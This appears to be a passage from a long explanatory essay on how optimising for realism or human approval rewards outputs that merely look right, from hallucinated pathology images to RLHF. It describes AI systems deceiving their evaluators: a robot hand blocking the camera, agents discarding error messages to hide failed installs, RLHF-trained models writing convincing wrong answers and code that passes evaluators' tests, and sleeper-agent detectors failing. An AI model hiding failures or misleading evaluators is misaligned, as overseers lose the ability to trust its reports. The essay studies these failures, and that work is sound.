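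Pathologists have missed false detail too. They normally dye a slice of tissue to examine it, but a neural network can predict the dyed image from a picture of undyed tissue. In *Autonomous Quality and Hallucination Assessment for Virtual Tissue Staining and Digital Pathology*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) made bad predictions by stopping a GAN's training early. They mixed these with good ones and asked three board-certified pathologists to rate the staining without seeing the real dyed tissue. Undertrained networks produced 61 of the 127 kidney images and 40 of the 99 lung images in the final sets. The pathologists rejected many of the bad images but accepted some that contained realistic false tissue.

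Huang and colleagues built a classifier that rejected every image from the undertrained networks, also without seeing the real stain. They call this superhuman performance, but the comparison favours the classifier, which was trained to separate the output of good networks from that of bad ones, while the pathologists were rating how well the tissue was stained. The pathologists' failure is still informative, because in practice they would make diagnoses from these images.

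Researchers often skip expert judgement. *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction* (2026) found some form of reader assessment in only 21.7% of 263 studies, although its screening may have missed a few. Numerical error is a poor substitute for expert judgement. In one comparison by Arefeen and colleagues, the version of their model with the lower average error had more false detail in the brain's fluid-filled ventricles.

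### Why realism costs accuracy

More training data and better networks can reduce these errors, but only up to a mathematical limit. *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (Blau and Michaeli, 2017) distinguishes two goals for a system that restores degraded images, low distortion and high perceptual quality. Distortion is the average difference between the restored image and the original. Perceptual quality is how closely the system's outputs, taken together, resemble real images, whether or not each one matches its original.

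They measured perceptual quality by imagining an ideal observer who sees either a real image or a restored one, with equal probability, and has to say which it is. The observer is right with probability

½ + ½ *d*

where *d* is the total variation distance between the two distributions. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. With perfect realism, even the ideal observer can only guess. Real observers may do worse than the ideal one. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, radiologists recognized 45.0% of wholly synthetic X-rays as synthetic and 92.4% of real ones as real, which averages to 68.7%.

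Blau and Michaeli proved that, for any measure of distortion, the best achievable perceptual quality stays the same or gets worse as the allowed distortion falls. A poor system may be able to improve both accuracy and realism, but one at the limit can become more realistic only by becoming less accurate. With squared error, for example, the most accurate guess is an average of all the images that could have produced the measurements, and an average of sharp images is blurred. To produce a sharp image, a system has to output one of the possibilities, and it will often be the wrong one.

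Suppose the true value *X* follows N(0,1), and a scanner reports *Y*, which is *X* plus independent noise that also follows N(0,1). Given *Y*, the posterior for *X* is N(*Y*/2, ½), so the best estimate is *Y*/2, with a mean squared error of 0.5. These estimates have a variance of 0.5, while the true values have a variance of 1, so the estimates cluster too closely around zero. This is equivalent to blur in an image, but for a single number.

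Now replace the best estimate with a sample from the posterior, *Y*/2 + *Z*, where *Z* follows N(0,½) and is independent of everything else. The variance is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the samples have exactly the distribution of real data. Their error is

(*X* − *Y*/2) − *Z*

The error has two independent parts, each with a variance of 0.5, so the mean squared error is 1.0. If *Y* = 2, the best estimate is 1, while a sample might be 0.4 or 1.8. Both samples are ordinary values of *X*, and a viewer can't tell from either number how far it is from the truth.

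| Method | Variance of outputs | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate, *Y*/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average of five posterior samples | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Rescaled best estimate, *Y*/√2 | 1 | 0.586 |
| One posterior sample | 1 | 1.0 |
| Random draw from N(0,1), ignoring *Y* | 1 | 2.0 |

The last three methods produce exactly the same distribution of outputs, so an observer who sees only the outputs can't tell the methods apart, even though one ignores the scanner completely.

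Arefeen and colleagues averaged five posterior samples for each reconstruction, in effect giving up some realism for accuracy. They found that each additional sample reduced the error by less than the one before, as in the example, where averaging *n* samples gives an error of 0.5 + 0.5/*n*.

The rescaled estimate shows that perfect realism need not double the error. Blau and Michaeli proved that perfect realism requires at most doubling the squared error, and noted that the increase can be smaller. *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) gives the exact minimum, a result from *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space* (2021). The minimum error for perfect realism is the error of the best estimate plus the squared Wasserstein distance between the best estimates and real data. This distance measures how far one distribution has to move to become the other. Here the distance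 is 1 − √0.5, or about 0.293, so the minimum error is 0.5 + 0.293² ≈ 0.586.

*Looks Too Good To Be True* (Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter definition of realism, which requires the outputs for each measurement to match the full range of true images that could have produced it. The rescaled estimate fails because when *Y* = 2 it is always 1.41, while the true values are spread around 1. The paper measures uncertainty by entropy power, a quantity from information theory that equals the variance for a normal distribution. Under this definition, perfect realism requires at least twice the uncertainty that the measurements leave unavoidable, which in the example means 1.0 instead of 0.5.

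Cohen and colleagues also compared existing systems for sharpening photographs and filling in missing areas. None combined low uncertainty with high perceptual quality. They had to use an approximation because entropy is very hard to estimate for whole images. Their title and discussion equate uncertainty with hallucination, but entropy power measures the spread of the errors, so doubling it doesn't mean twice as many false lesions.

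Blau and Michaeli's own comparison of 16 super-resolution methods fits the theory well. The most realistic methods had nearly √2 times the root-mean-square error of the most accurate ones, or about twice the squared error. Expert readers can also prefer the less accurate image. In *Enhancing Lesion Detection in Rat CT Images*, readers gave their highest ratings for lesion margins and overall quality to a method whose signal-to-noise score was about 4.4 decibels below the best, or roughly 2.8 times the squared error. Developers choosing between these methods by reader preference would have picked the one further from the original scans.

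### Small changes that affect what people see

Viewers can see an image perfectly well and still miss a reconstruction error. They can also misjudge the image itself. Slight changes to a picture can make a neural network label an elephant as a clock. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues reported in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023) that such adversarial images can influence people too, although for years people had seemed not to share this weakness.

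*Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on adversarial examples, describes a stronger demonstration by Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo. They trained image classifiers to resist small adversarial changes, then looked for somewhat larger changes that still altered the classifiers' answers. These changes also altered the judgements of people who saw the pictures for up to 0.8 seconds.

The study measured the size of a change by squaring the change in each colour value, adding the squares and taking the square root. Its changes went up to 30, while two photographs in the ImageNet collection typically differ by about 130. A change of 30 spread evenly over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels would alter each colour value by about 8% of its full range. Random changes of the same total size had no effect on people's judgements, so the effect depended on where the search placed the changes.

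However, most images that fool a neural network don't fool people. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that people's agreement with the networks' labels was weak and varied greatly between people and images. Some of this agreement came from people guessing by colour when they had few answers to choose from. With better controls, agreement fell almost to chance. Gaziv and colleagues probably succeeded because their classifiers had been trained to ignore changes that people ignore, which made them better models of human vision. A search that uses a good enough model of the viewer can therefore find errors that the viewer doesn't see. Ordinary guidance and MRI reconstruction don't use such a model.

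### What the viewer can check

Researchers disagree about whether errors that nobody would notice should count. *Hallucination Score* (2025), a method for grading super-resolution, accepts invented texture if it would not look out of place to a person. It penalizes changes to the meaning of a scene and unpleasant details such as distorted faces. This suits holiday photographs, where viewers rarely care about the exact position of each leaf, but it is riskier for chest scans, where a small patch of plausible texture might be what the doctor is looking for.

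*VHA* (2026) applies a standard closer to the doctor's by comparing the restored image with the original. It uses a vision-language model to write questions and answers from each image, then checks each set against both images. A detail that appears only in the restored image counts as unsupported, and one that appears only in the original counts as missing or altered. This can catch a false detail that looks natural, but only if the original is available.

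The human verdict *h* on the CT scan with two bowel loops is high for a doctor who sees only that image and low for one who also has the original. The verdict depends on whether the evaluator can check what the image shows about the patient.

Text can also contain both visible errors and errors that readers miss. Anyone can spot garbled lettering, but readers will miss a wrong dose in a fluent discharge letter unless they have the patient's chart. Someone judging an answer about a story they haven't read has a similar problem. In both images and text, whether an error is a visible artifact or fools the evaluator depends on whether the evaluator has the information needed to find it.

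A hospital could check every accelerated scan against a full one, but doing the full scan would defeat the purpose of accelerating it. Another check, which doesn't need a full scan, is to draw several posterior samples and see where they differ. In the examples Arefeen and colleagues examined, the samples varied more in regions with larger errors, so a doctor could treat regions where the samples differ with suspicion. But every sample uses the same prior, so if the training data contained almost no examples of a rare lesion, all the samples may omit it.

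## How training on approval can favour outputs that only look right

If developers train a language model on the approval of readers who can't check its discharge letters against the patients' charts, the model will write more letters of the kind those readers approve, including ones with errors they couldn't find.

### From verdicts to a trained model

The people who compare replies in RLHF may lack the knowledge or time to find an error, or a reply may describe work they never saw. If they approve of a bad reply for one of these reasons, the verdict *h* is higher than the quality *q*.

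To train the reward model on these choices, developers usually assume that a person picks reply A over reply B with probability

1 / (1 + exp(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

where *r* is the reward model's raw score. If people pick A 80% of the time, for example, the two scores should differ by log 4, or about 1.39. The reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons and has to extrapolate to unfamiliar replies, so its score may not match the verdict that people would have given. This is the gap *s* − *h*.

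Training the language model against these scores then changes which replies it writes, but not the score a given reply receives. The replies with the highest scores tend to be ones the scorer overrates. If ten replies all deserve a score of 0.5, but each score contains a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest of the ten scores will be about 0.65 on average.

Retraining the reward model, as Cannell suggested, can correct many of these mistakes. If the model overrates nonsense, developers can show the nonsense to people and record that they dislike it. But people who couldn't tell that an answer was false will probably approve similar answers, so retraining on their ratings preserves the error.

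### The best distribution under a KL penalty

Let *p*₀(*y*) be the probability that the starting model writes reply *y*, and *p*(*y*) the probability after training. Training usually tries to maximize the average over the trained model's replies of

*r*(*y*) − β log [*p*(*y*) / *p*₀(*y*)]

The second term is the KL penalty, and β is its price. The whole expression equals −β times

log [*p*(*y*) / (*p*₀(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β))]

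Apart from a constant, the average of this logarithm is the KL divergence between *p* and a distribution proportional to the denominator. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The best distribution is therefore proportional to

*p*₀(*y*) · exp(*r*(*y*)/β)

Guidance is designed to sample from the same kind of distribution, a prior multiplied by a classifier's probability raised to the power *w*. If the reward is the logarithm of that probability, then *w* = 1/β, so halving the penalty weight β is equivalent to doubling the guidance weight. Real training only approximates this optimum, but the formula shows which replies training makes more common.

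Suppose a language model answers difficult questions, and judges consider only whether an answer is convincing. They prefer a convincing answer to an unconvincing one 80% of the time, so the convincing answer scores 1.39 higher. If β is 0.6, training multiplies the odds of a convincing answer by exp(1.39/0.6), or about 10.

| Kind of answer | Share before training | Relative weight after training | Share after training |
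|---|---|---|---|
| Right and convincing | 30% | 300 | 65.2% |
| Right and unconvincing | 20% | 20 | 4.3% |
| Wrong and convincing | 10% | 100 | 21.7% |
| Wrong and unconvincing | 35% | 35 | 7.6% |
| Gibberish | 5% | 5 | 1.1% |

Training raises accuracy from 50% to about 70% and reduces gibberish from 5% to about 1%. But it also raises the false positive rate, the proportion of wrong outputs (including gibberish) that evaluators judge to be right, from 20% to about 71%.

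Accuracy improves because convincing answers are more likely to be right. Before training, three quarters of them were right, compared with a third of the others, and training makes convincing answers more common. Someone who accepts every answer is therefore better off after training. A convincing answer still has a 75% chance of being right, but someone who acts on convincing answers and looks up the rest now acts on a wrong answer about 22% of the time, up from 10%, because they look up fewer answers.

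Beyond this point, stronger optimization improves accuracy very little. With β at 0.2, training multiplies the odds by about 1,000. Accuracy approaches its ceiling of 75%, and more than 99% of the remaining errors are convincing. Better judges would improve accuracy more. If they caught enough errors to reduce the multiplier for wrong but convincing answers from 10 to 5, accuracy would be 78% and the false positive rate 56%.

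This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone. Training only makes some answers more common and others rarer, depending on how people reacted to them.

### Breakdowns that readers catch

The KL penalty protects well against bizarre text because it keeps the trained model close to the starting model. Suppose the reward model mistakenly gives a high score to a certain string of symbols, which the starting model would write once in 10²⁰ replies. To become as common as a kind of answer that starts at 10%, the string would need to gain a factor of 10¹⁹ on it. With β at 0.6, the string would need a score advantage of about 26, while the advantage for convincing answers in the example was only 1.39.

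The penalty protects much less against plausible errors, because it depends on how probable a reply was under the starting model, not on whether it is true. People often write false statements in good grammar, so a model trained on their text gives fluent errors a substantial probability. In the example, wrong but convincing answers started at 10% and did not need a large advantage to become common.

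Text does break down visibly when the score is crude enough. A common way to grade a summary is to count how many of its words also appear in one written by a person. If the person wrote "The council rejected the new bridge on Monday", a program could get full marks for individual words with "On Monday the new bridge rejected the council". Researchers who trained summarizers to maximize word overlap got high scores, but people found the summaries hard to read. The researchers could improve readability by combining the overlap score with ordinary training on human-written summaries, which restores some of the prior.

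Strong guidance can also make text incoherent. A program can compute the probability of each next word with and without the prompt and exaggerate the difference, as image generators do. Suppose a prompt about volcanoes raises the probability of "the" from 0.5 to 0.6, and of "magma" from 0.00001 to 0.001. At a guidance weight of 1, "the" is 600 times as likely as "magma". At a weight of 3, the relative weights are 0.5 × 1.2³ ≈ 0.86 for "the" and 0.00001 × 100³ = 10 for "magma". The program now picks "magma" where the sentence needs "the", and if this happens at every word, it produces a list of volcano-related words instead of sentences.

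As with the oversaturated pictures, the error here is a mismatch between the score and people's judgment. Training on human approval largely removes such failures, because readers reject the text and the reward model learns to reject it too. But the reward model can't learn to reject errors that readers accept.

### When evaluators see only part of what happened

In 2017, Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Alex Ray of OpenAI described a simulated robot hand that had learned to fool its evaluators. The hand had to grasp a ball, and people judged its attempts from video taken by one camera. It learned to place itself between the ball and the camera, so that it appeared to be holding the ball when it wasn't. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth. A better reward model trained on the old videos would have kept the error.

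*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) mentions this case and develops a general theory of RLHF for evaluators who see only part of what an agent does. In its simplest example, an agent installs software on a user's computer, and the evaluator reads only the log. The agent first installs graphics drivers, which earns 1 point. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, which runs computations on graphics cards. Success earns another 10 points, and failure loses 5. The agent can also add an instruction that discards error messages. If the installation then fails, the log contains nothing about CUDA, although an evaluator who knew what had happened would want to take off 6 points, 5 for the failure and 1 for concealing it.

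The evaluator knows that if a log doesn't mention CUDA, the agent either stopped after the drivers, for a total of 1, or hid a failure, for a total of 1 − 6 = −5. If the evaluator thinks these are equally likely, the log appears to be worth −2. A log with an honest error message is worth 1 − 5 = −4. The evaluator therefore rates the hidden failure above the reported one, although the hidden failure is worse.

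Suppose the installation succeeds half the time. Success is worth 11 in total, with or without error messages. The agent that reports failures has a true value of ½ × 11 + ½ × (−4) = 3.5, and its apparent value is the same. The agent that hides failures has a true value of ½ × 11 + ½ × (−5) = 3, but its apparent value is ½ × 11 + ½ × (−2) = 4.5. RLHF rewards the apparent value, so it selects the agent that hides failures.

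### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The general theory uses the same two quantities. The true value of everything that happened, *G*, corresponds to *q*, and the apparent value, *G*_obs, corresponds to *h*. The evaluator calculates *G*_obs by averaging the true values of all the sequences of events that could have produced the observations, weighted by how likely each sequence seems.

Lang and colleagues prove that if each state of the world always produces the same observation, a standard reward model trained on unlimited comparisons learns *G*_obs exactly, apart from an added constant that doesn't affect the choice of behaviour. So *s* − *h* is effectively zero, and whatever goes wrong comes from *h* − *q*. They divide this gap into an overestimation error, max(0, *G*_obs − *G*), and an underestimation error, max(0, *G* − *G*_obs). They then define two failures by comparing the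 agent's behaviour with the behaviour that is truly best:

- Deceptive inflation: the average overestimation error is higher, and so is the average apparent value.
- Overjustification: the average underestimation error is lower, and so is the average true value.

Filan (2024) interviewed Scott Emmons, one of Lang's co-authors, in *33*, an episode of the podcast AXRP. Emmons illustrated deceptive inflation and overjustification with childhood memories of cleaning the house. Sweeping dirt under the couch was deceptive inflation, because it made his parents think the house was cleaner than it was. His example of overjustification was carrying the broom through the living room on the way to every other room so that his parents could see him working. This told them more about his efforts, but the cleaning took longer and he interrupted their television.

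The agent that hides failures shows deceptive inflation. Its average overestimation error is 4.5 − 3 = 1.5, while an agent that reports failures has none. The same example leads to overjustification if the installation rarely succeeds and the evaluator is very suspicious. The table gives the values in both cases.

| Agent's behaviour after installing the drivers | True value (50% success, 50% suspicion) | Apparent value (50% success, 50% suspicion) | True value (10% success, 90% suspicion) | Apparent value (10% success, 90% suspicion) |
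|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and reports failures | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides failures | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |

With a 10% chance of success, the agent should stop after installing the drivers. But the log then shows nothing about the next installation, and an evaluator who is 90% sure that the agent hid a failure rates it at −4.4. RLHF therefore selects the agent that attempts the installation and reports the probable failure, even though this is worse work, because the report proves that the agent isn't hiding anything.

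Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these failures must occur whenever the behaviour RLHF selects isn't truly best and the truly best behaviour doesn't have the highest apparent value. For any behaviour, the average apparent value minus the average true value equals the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error. The behaviour RLHF selects has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the best behaviour, so this difference is larger for the selected behaviour. That is possible only if its overestimation error is higher or its underestimation error is lower. Given the higher apparent value and lower true value, higher overestimation meets the definition of deceptive inflation, and lower underestimation meets the definition of overjustification.

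The result also applies to direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains the language model on people's choices without a separate reward model. Omitting the reward model doesn't help if people based their choices on incomplete observations.

In another example, an agent told to install NumPy, a Python library for mathematics, can get credit for work it never did. A successful installation normally leaves no message in the log, so a missing message can mean that the installation worked or that the agent skipped it. The agent can turn on detailed logging to prove success, but the evaluator dislikes long logs. With a 50% chance of success and a penalty of 1 point for a detailed log, RLHF selects an agent that skips the installation if the evaluator thinks there is more than a 30% chance that no message means success. Below 30%, it selects one that fills the log with details the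 evaluator doesn't want.

### How suspicious an evaluator should be

In the CUDA example, an evaluator who thinks there is a probability *P* that the agent hid a failure values a silent log at 1 − 6*P*. A reported failure is worth −4, so training favours honest reports only if *P* is above 5/6, or about 83%. Lang and colleagues trained reward models on a simulated evaluator's choices and found that the agent's behaviour switched exactly where the formula predicted.

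No fixed level of suspicion is both accurate and effective here. Filan pointed out that the evaluator's beliefs affect which agent training produces, and must then match that agent to be accurate. When the installation succeeds half the time, suspicion below 83% produces an agent that always hides its failures, so the evaluator was too trusting, while suspicion above 83% produces one that never hides them, so the evaluator was too suspicious. An evaluator could still choose to be too suspicious, since this leads to the better agent. But when the installation has only a 10% chance of success, the same suspicion leads the agent to attempt it pointlessly. Filan regarded overjustification as partly a downside of reasonable caution, and Emmons agreed that one could see it as a tax. But Emmons also found it hopeful, because it shows that RLHF gives an agent some incentive to tell people about work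 it has done well.

If the evaluator knew exactly how the agent behaved and reasoned perfectly about the consequences, average apparent value would equal average true value. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, and an evaluator with that knowledge would have little need to judge the agent from logs.

Lang and colleagues also tested whether the learning algorithm could compensate. Ordinary RLHF treats each choice as a judgement of what really happened. Their modified version uses what the evaluator saw and believed to infer the true values. It selected the right action in three of four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF had selected the wrong one, although they attribute one of these successes to luck.

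The modified version failed on the agent that hides CUDA failures. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent would have discarded an error message, so the evaluator's choices reveal only an average value for the two kinds of success. A reward that is much too high for one and too low for the other fits those choices as well as the correct reward does. Even with unlimited data and a perfect description of the evaluator's beliefs, the algorithm can pick such a reward, and the agent can keep hiding failures.

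The logs in these examples leave out facts that the evaluator needs, but a person judging an essay or a proof can see all of it and still misjudge it. Emmons told Filan that he had this case in mind too. A chess player sees the whole board, but a program that examines ten times as many continuations will find consequences that are in effect hidden from the player. The paper proves nothing precise about evaluators with limited time or ability, so its results apply to them only by analogy, though the analogy is reasonable.

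### How closely annotators pay attention

The theory also assumes an idealized evaluator, who weighs every explanation for a log and makes only random mistakes when choosing. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether real annotators would notice if someone switched their choices.

Wu recruited 50 paid participants through Prolific, a website for research studies. Each participant compared 20 pairs of replies from a public RLHF dataset and picked the better reply in each pair. After ten of the pairs, the next page showed only one reply and asked the participant to explain their choice in writing. On six of these pages, it was the reply they had picked. On the other four, it was the reply they had rejected, under a heading that said they had picked it.

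Participants noticed only 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 people noticed none. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In the original experiments, people picked the face they preferred from two photographs and usually failed to notice when the experimenter handed them the other one.

One participant picked a reply that connected Lucifer's title "morning star" with the planet Venus. The next page showed the other reply, which said that Lucifer is a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The participant praised it for giving "specific and accurate information".

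Not all the undetected swaps were like this. Wu used language models to classify the justifications and checked the classifications by hand. In 21% of the swaps, people gave reasons that came from the reply they were shown. In another 34.5%, their reasons matched the reply they had originally chosen, so they had apparently remembered it without objecting to the swap. The remaining 35.5% gave reasons too vague to trace to either reply.

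This is good evidence that annotators can be inattentive, but it doesn't mean that 91% of RLHF labels are wrong, or that people miss 91% of false answers. The replies were swapped after people had made their choices, which doesn't happen in normal annotation. The page also displayed only one reply, while professional annotation tools often keep both in view. Participants' agreement with the dataset's existing labels is more relevant to label quality, and it was only 56.1%, when guessing would give 50%. Some of this disagreement may come from differences in taste, but a reward model trained on such labels has a weak signal to learn from.

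Replacing human evaluators with language models doesn't reliably solve the problem. Wu told 15 models that they had chosen the reply they had rejected. Nine almost always objected, but some did so only because they could compare the claim with their own written reasons. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim 1.5% of the time when it had given reasons for its choice, but 51.7% of the time when it hadn't.

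To estimate how much harm bad labels would do, Wu then flipped some of them before training reward models. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected replies halved when about 16% of the labels were flipped for a small model, and about 33% for a larger one. Yet with 10% of labels flipped, the small model's accuracy at predicting people's choices fell by less than one percentage point, so a developer who checked only accuracy would probably miss the problem.

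The damaged reward models also gave misleading signs of progress. Wu generated 64 replies to each of 200 prompts and had each reward model pick the best from increasingly large samples. As the samples grew, a model trained with half its labels flipped gave its picks higher scores, but a reward model trained on the original labels rated those picks no better than random ones. The same effect appears in the example of ten equally good replies, where the highest score mostly reflects a lucky error.

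Random mistakes weaken the reward without favouring convincing errors. If 30% of labels are flipped at random, an 80% preference looks like a 62% preference, and the score difference shrinks from 1.39 to 0.49. Training favours convincing wrong answers only if the judges' mistakes consistently favour those answers, as they did in the five-category example. Wu's experiment can't show how often real mistakes do this, because its pairs had no answer key to check people's choices against.

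## The experiment on convincing wrong answers and the challenge to it

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human approval makes wrong answers more convincing. People judged small language models' answers to tasks with an answer key, before and after RLHF. After training, they approved more of the answers, although the answers were hardly more often correct. The paper, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, is the best-known evidence that such training produces failures that pass evaluation. In 2026, three researchers who had set out to build on it argued that faults in the training setup may have caused much of the effect.

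Earlier researchers had deliberately made models mislead people by telling the models to deceive, training them on malicious examples or designing rewards for them to exploit. Wen and colleagues call this I-sophistry, for "intended". They were looking for U-sophistry, for "unintended", and said they had used a standard RLHF pipeline, so any misleading answers would be a side effect of normal practice. The later dispute is mostly about that claim.

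### Two tasks and three training scores

The reading task used QuALITY, a dataset of questions about stories and articles that average about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words. Wen and colleagues gave the model two answers to each question, the right one and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to pick one and write an argument for it. Several readers with no time limit had already established which answer was right.

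The programming task used APPS, a collection of difficult problems with an average of 34 unit tests each. A unit test runs the program on one input and checks the result. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

Wen and colleagues used two models, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder, each with about 7 billion parameters. They first trained Llama 2 to imitate 531 answers and arguments from an earlier study, and DeepSeek-Coder to imitate 2,148 reference programs. They then trained both models further with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm widely used for RLHF.

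In this experiment the answer key gives the true quality *q*, and the evaluators give the verdict *h*. Wen and colleagues tried three versions of the training score *s*:

- The task-specific score for reading came from a reward model trained on people's judgements of answers and arguments about QuALITY stories. Those people had worked without a time limit.
- The general score for reading came from a reward model trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, see replies from two models and pick the better one.
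- The programming score was 1 if a program passed the two easiest unit tests for the problem and 0 otherwise.

The programming score did not use a reward model, because there were too few human judgements to train one. Wen and colleagues designed it to imitate their evaluators, who in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program. The score correlated at 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between two evaluators' verdicts. Correctness correlated at 0.49 with the verdicts, so two easy tests predicted them better than correctness did.

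### The evaluators

Wen and colleagues hired 45 people through the freelancing website Upwork to judge the reading answers. Most were teachers, writers, editors or students. After a training round, they kept 35 and dropped those who did badly, especially people who agreed with whatever the model argued. For programming, they hired 20 students of computer science or electronic engineering and kept 10.

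The evaluators judged outputs from the starting and trained models on 250 questions for each dataset, without knowing which model had produced each output. No evaluator saw the same question twice. They had 3 minutes to judge a reading answer, with the whole passage available, and 10 minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own tests. They gave their confidence that the output was correct as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and anything above 50% counted as approval. They earned more for correct verdicts, such as $3 instead of $1.50 for a reading answer.

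These conditions were in some ways better than those of ordinary annotation. Wen and colleagues note that people who compare chatbot replies online are often untrained and may spend only a minute on each comparison. Still, in three minutes, an evaluator reading 250 words a minute could read only about a fifth of an average story, though they could also go straight to a part that the argument mentioned.

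### What changed after training

People approved more outputs in every setting, but correctness barely changed. Wen and colleagues report that on the reading task with the general score, approval rose by 9.4 percentage points while correctness fell by 1.8.

| Setting | Change in approval | Verdicts that were wrong | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific score | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
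| Reading, general score | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

An evaluator who was unsure about a right answer counted as rejecting it, which is one reason more than half of the verdicts could be wrong.

Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate only from questions that both the starting model and the trained model got wrong, so the increase can't come from a change in which questions the model failed. Their sampling method implies that each rate is based on about 100 questions. With 100 independent judgements per rate, the difference between two rates has a standard error of about 7 points, so increases of 18 to 24 points are unlikely to be chance.

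The figures also show where the extra approval came from. Let *A* be the share of all outputs that people approved, *C* the share that were correct and *E* the share that people misjudged. A misjudged output is either wrong and approved or right and rejected. A little algebra then gives

share wrong and approved = (*A* + *E* − *C*)/2

share right and approved = (*A* − *E* + *C*)/2

With the general score, *A* rose by 9.4 points, *E* rose by 7.4 and *C* fell by 1.8. So the share of outputs that were wrong and approved rose by 9.3 points, and the share that were right and approved rose by 0.1. Assuming correctness in programming did not change, the first share rose by about 14 points and the second stayed about the same. With the task-specific score, the first rose by about 11 points and the second fell by about 5, so people approved fewer right answers than before. Each of these estimates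 could be off by several points, but almost all the extra approval seems to have gone to wrong outputs.

Wen and colleagues checked whether a few gullible evaluators could explain the result. Error rates rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific score, 76% with the general score and 90% in programming. The programming result has a *p*-value of 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, because there were only ten evaluators. Evaluators also didn't try less hard on the trained model's answers. In the reading task, they used the full three minutes for both models. In programming, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

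People also became more confident in their mistakes. After the model's training, evaluators on the reading task more often gave wrong answers a confidence of 100%. The programmers more often gave wrong programs a confidence of 75%, perhaps because they knew the problems were hard.

### How the wrong outputs convinced people

Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the starting model's inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. In a question about open-access journals, the trained model supported the wrong answer with supposed quotations full of percentages and sums of money. An evaluator accepted the answer and gave the statistics as a reason. In a question about a science-fiction story, both versions answered that the Belphins, who govern Earth, were aliens, but the right answer was robots. The evaluator saw that the starting model's quotation didn't support this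 answer, but accepted the trained model's selection of evidence from the story.

The starting model also contradicted itself. In one answer it argued for option A at first and for option B by the end, and the evaluator noticed. The trained model argued for one option throughout. Its errors in reasoning, such as a step in a causal argument that didn't follow from the one before, were usually harder to find.

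In programming, evaluators often caught the starting model's mistakes with their first test. The trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, although training had never used those tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the tests in APPS. The starting model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the APPS tests, but the evaluator rejected it.

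The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions (small named pieces of code that each do one job) and more separate paths through the code. Evaluators who couldn't follow the logic relied on their own simple tests, and training had rewarded programs for passing tests of that kind. And the trained model made fewer of the errors that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

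Some of the rise in approval of wrong answers is ordinary improvement. A model that stops contradicting itself argues more convincingly, even for wrong answers. The starting model for the reading task was trained on only 531 examples, so it had a lot of room to improve. But if training had simply made every argument clearer, people should also have approved more of the right answers, and the figures above show no sign of that.

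### Training on the answer key

Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. They rewarded the reading model only for picking the right answer, and the programming model only for passing all the APPS tests. Evaluators then judged the results on 160 of the 250 questions.

Correctness increased in this control, while approval rose slightly or fell. The false positive rate rose much less than in the main experiment. Programmers became more confident, and their confidence better matched the programs' correctness. On the reading task, evaluators often chose "not sure" because the model's arguments were unconvincing even when its answers were right.

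The control shows that the training code could improve correctness when the score rewarded it. It is weaker evidence about what made the reading arguments persuasive, because it scored only the model's chosen option against an answer key, not the argument the model wrote afterward. Comparing the main experiment with training on a reward model that graded arguments and could check them against the story would be more informative.

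### A detector that didn't work

Wen and colleagues then tried to detect the wrong outputs from inside the model. Researchers at Anthropic had trained a "sleeper agent", a model that wrote flawed code whenever its prompt contained a particular trigger. Many of the same researchers later showed that a simple probe could detect this behavior. A probe is a small classifier that reads a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. To build theirs, the researchers asked the model whether it was a helpful AI, supplied the answers "yes" and "no", and subtracted the activations for one answer from those for the other. They then measured how far the activations for a new output pointed in the resulting direction.

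A standard measure of a detector is the probability that it scores a bad output higher than a good one, which is 50% for guessing. The probe had scored 99.3% on the sleeper agent. Wen and colleagues strengthened the method with a small neural network and searched for the best settings. Their version still worked on the sleeper agent, but it did little better than guessing on their own model.

They concluded that detectors tested on deliberately misleading models may fail on models that mislead people as a side effect of training. That is a fair warning about how to test detectors, but the detector's failure doesn't show that the model concealed anything. A sleeper agent has to distinguish prompts with the trigger from those without it, so its activations must differ between the two. A small model that writes a wrong program may have no internal signal that the program is wrong, in which case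 a probe has nothing to detect.

### The missing stories

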